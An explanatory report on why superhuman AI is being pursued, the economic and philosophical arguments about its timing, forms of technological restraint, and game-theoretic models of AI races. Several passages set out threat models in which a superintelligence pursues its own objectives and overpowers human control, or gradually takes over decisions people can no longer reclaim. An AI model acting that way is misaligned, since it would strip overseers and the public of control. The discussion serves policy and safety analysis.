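# Why superhuman AI is being built, and what restrained technologies show about stopping or slowing it

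## What superhuman AI is and what restraint means

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it as of December 2026. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to, and many scientists, politicians and company insiders want them to slow down or stop. The main evidence on whether anyone could make them stop comes from past cases in which societies declined to build a technology that powerful people wanted, or abandoned one partway through.

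The computer scientist Bill Joy described the problem in roughly its present form in April 2000. He was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had spent twenty-five years writing software for networks, so it was hard to dismiss him as an opponent of technology. His essay for the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Under robotics he included machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by about 2030. He worried that the products of all three fields could copy themselves, so that one mistake might multiply. Making them would also take only knowledge, which spreads, and not the rare ore and large plants that nuclear weapons had required.

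Joy considered three responses to the danger. Colonising space would abandon most of humanity, and the colonists would probably bring the same dangers with them. He thought defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. That left what he called relinquishment: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". He recognised an obstacle to this. Governments had developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and dangerous research was hard to separate from useful research. Critics thought this obstacle could not be overcome. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published the following month, dismissed Joy's thoughts on relinquishment as unrealistic, and many people still believe that a useful enough technology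 always gets built.

### Three things under one name

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in one field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), excludes them from superintelligence because it reserves the term for a general system with superhuman ability across virtually every field of human activity. The report places superintelligence far above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks.

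How far a system must exceed human ability to count as superintelligent is partly subjective. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets a lower standard. It requires only that a system can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet that standard by outperforming every individual and still be outperformed by a large corporation. Even a system that met the higher standard would be far from omnipotent, since physical and mathematical limits would still apply to it.

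Neither definition depends on whether the system acts on its own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, distinguishes capability (how well a system performs on benchmarks) from autonomy (how far it acts without a user's involvement). It includes an autonomy scale that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted from the levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight. In principle, a machine could surpass every living scientist at reasoning and still need a person to approve each step. In practice, capability and autonomy are hard to measure separately because most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

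Aguirre (2025) bases his policy proposal in *Keep the Future Human* on this distinction. He argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to block only those. Developers could keep improving AlphaFold, and also a broad and very capable assistant, as long as people kept real control of it. Someone who holds this view can consistently want superintelligence stopped and AI medicine sped up, so pointing to AlphaFold's benefits doesn't rebut their case for stopping superintelligence.

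### Where AI stands in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading models, called frontier models. Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China build competing models. Aguirre notes that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind (now part of Google) all set out to develop AGI.

The models have gone furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two Lean organisations certified it the next day after running it through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann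 Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* records that a panel of practised forecasters had given a 10% chance that at least one more of them would be solved by the end of the year. It is still unclear how the proof works. Claude's explanation in ordinary language came to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge declined to share it, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported.

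In software, Genewein and colleagues list a case in which an AI system translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also list a run in which OpenAI's AI, without human help, found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, and drafted patches for them.

AI's results are patchier in research on AI itself, which may matter most, because AI systems that do a growing share of the work of improving AI could speed up everything else. This is called recursive self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The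 agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) pointed out that work that looks finished can hide mistakes that take a person real effort to fix.

The models surpass people in some fields and fall short in others. Understanding AI offers two readings of the Riemann proof. Superintelligence may be close, or the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract work like mathematics and code, in which case a model that can produce such a proof would still be bad at planning a wedding. OpenAI's figures fit the second reading better for now, though a success rate that doubles in seven months gives little sign that progress is slowing.

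The expectation of further gains also rests on some arithmetic. Developers have steadily increased training compute, the number of calculations they use to train a model. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three more years. They say nobody can tell in advance how much more capable that would make AI.

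### Why some people expect catastrophe

The fear that gets the most attention is loss of control. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well on its training tasks, and they cannot tell from those numbers what goals the finished system will pursue. Getting AI systems to reliably do what people want is called the alignment problem. An alignment failure in a weak system is a nuisance that someone can fix. But Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that a superintelligence would have its own objectives and be able to overpower a country's security forces, and that no technical means of keeping it in check is in sight.

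Joy reprinted a slower version of the same fear, in which the machines seize nothing. People hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until the systems are too complicated for anyone to run and too necessary to switch off. (Joy had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and only on turning the page did he learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He thought the reasoning had some merit anyway.)

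A person who means harm can use an AI system's skills to cause it, even when the system is under human control. Miotti gives a recent example in Persuasion. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release in April 2026 because it could attack computer systems, and the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

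Superhuman AI could also concentrate power, even if it works as intended. Aguirre expects it to absorb much of economic and social life into systems run by a handful of companies, and he notes that many of the dangers would remain even if alignment were completely solved. All these dangers are forecasts about machines that don't exist yet. Mythos comes closest to observed evidence, but only for misuse.

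### Forms of restraint

Restraint is a decision not to develop a technology that someone has reason to want, or to delay or limit it. Giving up on a machine that could never have worked is not restraint, and neither is a delay that nobody chose. For example, English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

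Restraint can take several forms:

- Never developing the technology. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board, as Maas relates.
- Delaying it. OpenAI paused some of its training work in 2026 to strengthen security and monitoring after an incident, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).
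- Developing it without deploying it. Anthropic trained Mythos and then kept it from wide release.
- Limiting its use. The US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, its scaled-back public version, as Miotti in Persuasion recounts.
- Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to do this voluntarily in September 2026, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

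A moratorium is a stop that lasts for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute petition asks for one on superintelligence, to last at least until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed it since October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the first signatories.

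Who does the restraining matters a great deal. Joy took most of his hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons on its own and without preconditions. By his account, the reasoning was that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so an American programme would end up arming America's enemies. Many countries then agreed to give up these weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

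A single actor can restrain itself immediately, without anyone's consent. But if its rivals carry on, it alone bears the disadvantage, which may look unbearable in a race, where each developer gains by being first and so has reason to cut precautions. An agreement spreads the disadvantage among the parties, but it requires verification, a way for them to check that everyone is keeping their word. Joy thought verification was possible, but harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work. Maas reports that sceptics doubt either approach would work for AI, because the technology's advantages are too great for anyone to forgo alone and a global ban would be too hard to negotiate and enforce.

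### Three questions and the evidence on them

The case for or against building AI that exceeds human ability in every area rests mostly on arguments about how large the benefits would be, how likely disaster is, and whether narrower tools could deliver most of the benefits. Surveys are useful for learning what experts and the public believe, but those beliefs could be wrong.

Joy blamed "our habits, our desires, our economic system, and our competitive need to know" for the push to build it anyway. Aguirre adds each government's fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Much of this can be observed, because companies publish what they spend, governments publish their policies, and both show by their conduct what they will give up for speed. Researchers can use mathematical models of races to work out what a given set of incentives would lead to, provided that the models'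 assumptions hold. Experiments and war games place real people in an artificial version of the situation.

The evidence on whether anyone could stop or slow the development of superhuman AI is historical. It consists of long lists of restrained technologies, detailed studies of single cases, and attempts to slow AI itself. The lists probably undercount restraint because, as Maas observes, people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, while a weapon that nobody built leaves little or no record. But a compiler looking for restraint may also count projects that were dropped only because they were too expensive or didn't work. Telling the two apart requires a close look at who decided what, and why. Historians have done that for a small number of technologies, few of which had anything like AI's commercial value.

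## Arguments for and against building superhuman AI

People who want superhuman AI hope for some mix of cures, wealth, protection from other disasters and a larger future for humanity. These hopes rest on different premises and would justify different amounts of risk, but they all depend on the AI doing what people want.

The first argument for building superhuman AI is that it would do better science than people can, and so save lives by finding treatments sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is weakest on timing, because a new drug still has to pass clinical trials and reach patients.

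The economic argument is that human labour limits what an economy can produce, and AI could remove that limit. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare giving a cleaner better equipment with building a robot that cleans without a person. Even with better equipment, a cleaner can be in only one room at a time, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, and think full automation is desirable as well as inevitable. They expect it to bring vast abundance, much longer lives and an unprecedented burst of invention.

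Abundance helps people only if they get a share of it, and people who can't sell their labour have little to bargain with. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago quotes an estimate that Barnett himself had published earlier in 2025, which put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity, since rich countries already redistribute a lot of income. Drago doubts that governments would keep this up once they no longer needed their citizens' work, and points out that most oil states have served their people badly. People can live well without wages, so Barnett's estimate doesn't refute the argument from abundance, but it does mean that the benefit to ordinary people depends on politics.

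Superhuman AI might also protect people from other catastrophes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that it could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid wars. This argument is stronger the more dangerous the world already is, but it holds only if the AI prevents more danger than it adds.

### Future lives and present ones

The most ambitious argument concerns people who don't exist yet. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people at a time, assuming about 10¹³ stars and 10¹⁰ people around each. Each second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

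Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone who counts every possible future life equally should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today could bring their settlement forward by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time, which is no worse than a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never settling them. Cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

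Many people don't count that way. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, our duties are to people who exist or will exist anyway, and nobody is wronged by never being born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view gives speed more weight, because people alive now can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. He worked out the consequences in his 2026 paper, which sets future generations aside. Some 170,000 people already die every day, and he compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient soon, but without it the patient will certainly die later.

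Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

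That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, discounting future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses in later versions, would reduce it to about 44%, because most of the gain lies centuries away. And because life expectancy is an average, a launch that killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the rest 1,400 years would slightly raise it, though hardly anyone would call that a good outcome. Bostrom doesn't propose the threshold as a policy.

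A more realistic model allows for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (2.5%), m₁ the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining chance each year, this threshold is about 19%. At that level, another year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but roughly the same share of people would die of ordinary causes during the year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show no resulting delay if the chance of catastrophe starts at 5%, a delay of eight months if it starts at 20%, and 9.4 years at 50%.

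Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, before full deployment. His two papers support very different policies, mainly because they consider the welfare of different groups of people.

### Growth against extinction

Bostrom touches only briefly on how much money is worth to people who already have plenty. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put that at the centre of his model. He imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. The planner chooses T to maximise

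e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility (wellbeing) u that survivors get from their new level of consumption.

In Jones's model, the best plan is to run the AI until v(c) = g/δ, where g is the growth rate it brings, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Jones supposes that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, though he says he made up the risk figure. Then g/δ is 10, and the best plan is to run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

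How rich that is depends on the utility function:

- u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1
- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ > 1

The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth something.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The value of a year of life therefore rises very slowly. For it to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which is slightly more than the gap between American living standards and those of the poorest countries. That growth takes 40 years, over which the cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three, and the planner should accept it.

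If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7, however rich people become. People already have most of the wellbeing that money can give them and would lose all of it by dying, so the planner should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, the planner should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's utility of 6, and the planner should never turn the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

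In a second version, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
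| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For the higher values of γ, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot. In this model, extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does, so the planner can trade them against the chance of dying. Halving mortality cuts the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare from 2% to 1.5% a year. That makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more, which justifies up to a 25% chance of losing everything. Most of the jump in the table comes from this lower discount rate.

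Giving the future more weight widens the gap. With γ at 3 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9% if lives stay the same length and rises to 91% if mortality halves. The 91% is partly due to assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so that the population grows faster forever. Jones calculates that with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy would still be worth a 50% risk.

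Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because they imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Economists mostly use higher values. If those values are right, growth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction, and the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and on that view all these limits should be lower.

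### Consent and irreversibility

A heart patient decides about their own operation, but a company that launches superhuman AI imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused. Jones's numbers make this problem hard to dismiss, because two reasonable people who differ only in γ could disagree about whether a 2% risk or a 35% risk is too much. They could also disagree because of their circumstances. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

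Some people refuse the gamble even though their age gives them more reason than most to take it. In *full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, the 58-year-old mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent.

Supporters of rapid development can answer that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, on patients who would rather accept the risks of AI. They are right, so consent can't settle the matter unless everyone agrees. But the lack of consent is still a reason not to let a handful of companies make the decision. Amodei, who runs one of them, accepts that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

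The other objection is that extinction is irreversible, while a society that waits can still decide to build superhuman AI later, when it will know more. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle on these grounds in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that when the possible harm is extreme and nobody can estimate its likelihood, people should assess the danger before going ahead.

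But delay isn't fully reversible either. Patients will die during it, and Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent. How much this matters again depends on whether future generations count as well as people alive today. Future generations could still build superhuman AI after a 50-year delay, so if they count, most of the value would remain. But for most people over 60 today, a 50-year delay would have the same effect as a ban, because they would die before it ended.

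### Getting the benefits from narrower systems

Bostrom's go/no-go model compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine stays roughly as it is. If other kinds of AI could find the cures, only the benefits superintelligence added beyond those cures should count in its favour. Bostrom recognises this, and a later version of his model assumes that mortality falls to its post-superintelligence level before launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, this change lengthens the best pause from 6.3 years to 18.

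Three proposals aim to supply those benefits by leaving out part of what makes a superhuman agent dangerous.

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, imagines a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded job with limited time and resources and then stops. One might design a circuit and another might test it. Other services would automate AI research itself and build new services as people needed them. Together they could outperform humans at any task, although no single system would have long-term goals of its own. The difficulty is that a service that coordinates all the others in pursuit of a broad goal starts to look like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

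The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build AI without goals. They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions a system can take). They argue that a system needs all three to cause a loss of control, so removing one should prevent most such disasters. Their "Scientist AI" is intelligent but has no goals and can do almost nothing except answer questions.

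It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weighs each by how well it explains the data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over those theories. Each question has only one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for the effect it would have on the world. Users can rule out self-fulfilling predictions by asking about an imaginary world in which the AI doesn't exist.

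A scientist could use such a system to find promising hypotheses and design experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance exceeds a set limit. But exact calculation is usually impossible, so a neural network would approximate the probabilities, and the strict guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit. The design is also easy to misuse. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer, and reporting the results back. They conclude that no technical design is enough without laws and treaties.

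Aguirre's plan would block only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it would still allow driverless cars, which aren't general. To keep developers from building such systems, he proposes hard limits on computational power and stricter liability and safety standards. This is the least technically demanding of the three, since nobody has to invent a new kind of AI, but it may be the hardest politically because it forbids something that companies want to sell.

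### Whether agents would outcompete tools

Barnett and colleagues think all such plans will fail in the market. Tools need people to use them, and people are slow and expensive. A firm that replaces its staff with autonomous systems can expand without hiring, so it will beat a firm that gives its staff better tools. The same would hold between countries.

The cleaning robot example shows the value of autonomy, but it doesn't show that cleaning a room requires superhuman general intelligence. A robot that cleaned perfectly and could do nothing else would attract the same customers, and Aguirre's proposal would allow it. The argument counts against his proposal only if machines that combine all three properties outperform a collection of narrower machines. That is most plausible for jobs that mix many skills over long periods, such as running a company or a research programme.

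For an AI agent to speed up work, human time also has to be the bottleneck. In drug development, much of the delay comes from growing cells and following patients, and an agent that works around the clock can't make patients respond sooner. A tool that picks better drug candidates might deliver most of the gain.

Drago argues that tools for workers have more potential customers than systems that replace workers, so the companies that make the tools will learn faster and cut costs, as makers of solar panels did. He also relied on the poor performance of agents in 2025, but OpenAI's agents have improved since then, so that part of his argument is out of date. He concedes that both visions are highly speculative, and neither he nor Mechanize compares the two approaches on the same work.

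Mechanize is probably right about what happens if governments leave the market alone. Bengio and colleagues, who want the opposite outcome, also say that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. But rules also affect which products win. If a company had to pay for the harm its agents caused, as Aguirre proposes, agents would lose some of their price advantage. Agents could also win in the market without being better for society, if much of the danger fell on people who neither bought nor sold them, which economists call an externality.

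### Eventually, now, and by whom

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that it would be good to build superhuman AI eventually, that it would be good to build it now, and that it would be good if a particular company built it.

Many opponents accept the first claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban with no end date in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence after a very long delay. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay, Aguirre wants humanity to hold off "at least for a while". The astronomical number of future lives is a reason to build superhuman AI eventually, but almost no reason to hurry.

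The case for building superhuman AI now also requires an argument that the harm from waiting outweighs the gain in safety. The person-affecting view can provide one, but whether to build now still depends on how quickly safety research is reducing the danger, and nobody has a good measurement of that. In Bostrom's tables, an immediate launch is best both when the danger is small and when it is moderate but research is making little or no progress. These situations are very different, and a developer that can't tell which one it is in shouldn't find the tables very reassuring.

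The third claim concerns the builder's own interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier paper on the timing problem that Bostrom credits to D. Binder (2021), concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Such people hope to escape old age and lose nothing personally if future generations never exist. A founder who also expects wealth or fame has even more reason to go ahead. A company's willingness to take the risk is therefore weak evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

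Companies more often argue that if they didn't build superhuman AI, someone worse would. Amodei, although he now wants the industry to slow down, writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument holds only if someone else would succeed anyway, if they would do it worse, and if joining in doesn't speed everyone up enough to cancel the advantage. Who builds superhuman AI matters a great deal if people can control it but hardly at all if they can't, which is why Andrea Miotti, writing in Persuasion, says that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building it. Every company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make this argument for building it, and if several act on it at once, they may together speed up the race that each gives as its reason for joining.

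## Mathematical models of AI races

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when both sides want it.

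Mathematical models of AI races use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. To model a race, a researcher writes down what each developer can do and how much it values each outcome. The researcher then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own, though the outcome can still be terrible for all of them.

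### Two games that look alike

Suppose companies A and B can each hold back or race, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In a prisoner's dilemma, their rankings are as follows, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same goes for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because A would want to race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

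A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Its payoffs are the same as the prisoner's dilemma's, except that the 3s and 4s are swapped.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does, whether that is holding back or racing. Both companies holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Hassabis's answer describes this kind of game, which is called a stag hunt.

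Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out how much trust is enough. Let p be the probability that A gives to B holding back. Call A's payoffs a if both hold back, b if only A does, c if only B does, and d if neither does. A should hold back when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

With the numbers from the stag hunt, this holds whenever p is above one half. With those from the prisoner's dilemma, it never holds.

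Under this inequality, cooperation becomes more attractive if companies trust each other more, if joint restraint brings greater benefits (a rises), if being the only careful company is less of a disadvantage (b rises), if cheating on a careful rival brings smaller benefits (c falls), or if a mutual race looks worse (d falls). Once c drops below a, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A law that made companies pay for the harm they caused could lower c that far. Askell and colleagues note that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some remedies, such as better information about a rival's intentions, work only in a stag hunt.

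Repetition can also give a prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, because a company that expects to face the same rivals again may hold back to avoid retaliation. This incentive weakens if AI starts to improve so quickly that a single round decides the race.

People who favour racing usually assume that the first table applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing sacrifices safety and makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, racing doesn't serve even a country that cares only about itself.

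### Capability, safety and enmity

Real developers can be more or less careful, and some are ahead of others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both differences in the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

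Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Doing so is worth s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore gains nothing by cutting safety when

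s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. For example, if the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, and winning that way would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

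To find the average danger, suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Small gaps are then more common than large ones (the density of Δ is 2(1 − Δ)), and the average probability of disaster is

∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = e − e²/3.

At full enmity this is 2/3, and at half enmity it is 5/12.

The risk in these figures depends on how much teams fear being beaten relative to a disaster, not on how frightened they are overall. Here e is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster. A team that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as being beaten has an e of 0.1, and two such teams run a risk of just under 10%. The risk is highest when teams fear being beaten about as much as they fear a disaster.

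Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for more teams and for teams that know less. The table shows the results of these formulas for the same range of capabilities.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
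| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every row of the table, five teams are more dangerous than two at the same level of enmity. When teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help them win.

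It is less clear whether teams should learn about their rivals. At half enmity, two teams are safer if each can see the other's capability. But if capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, so that skill mattered more relative to risk-taking, two teams at full enmity would be safer if each knew only its own capability (a 33% chance of disaster, against 42% if each could see the other's). A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins when skill matters more. For the same reason, adding teams can reduce the danger in this case.

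### Luck, laggards and shared safety methods

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

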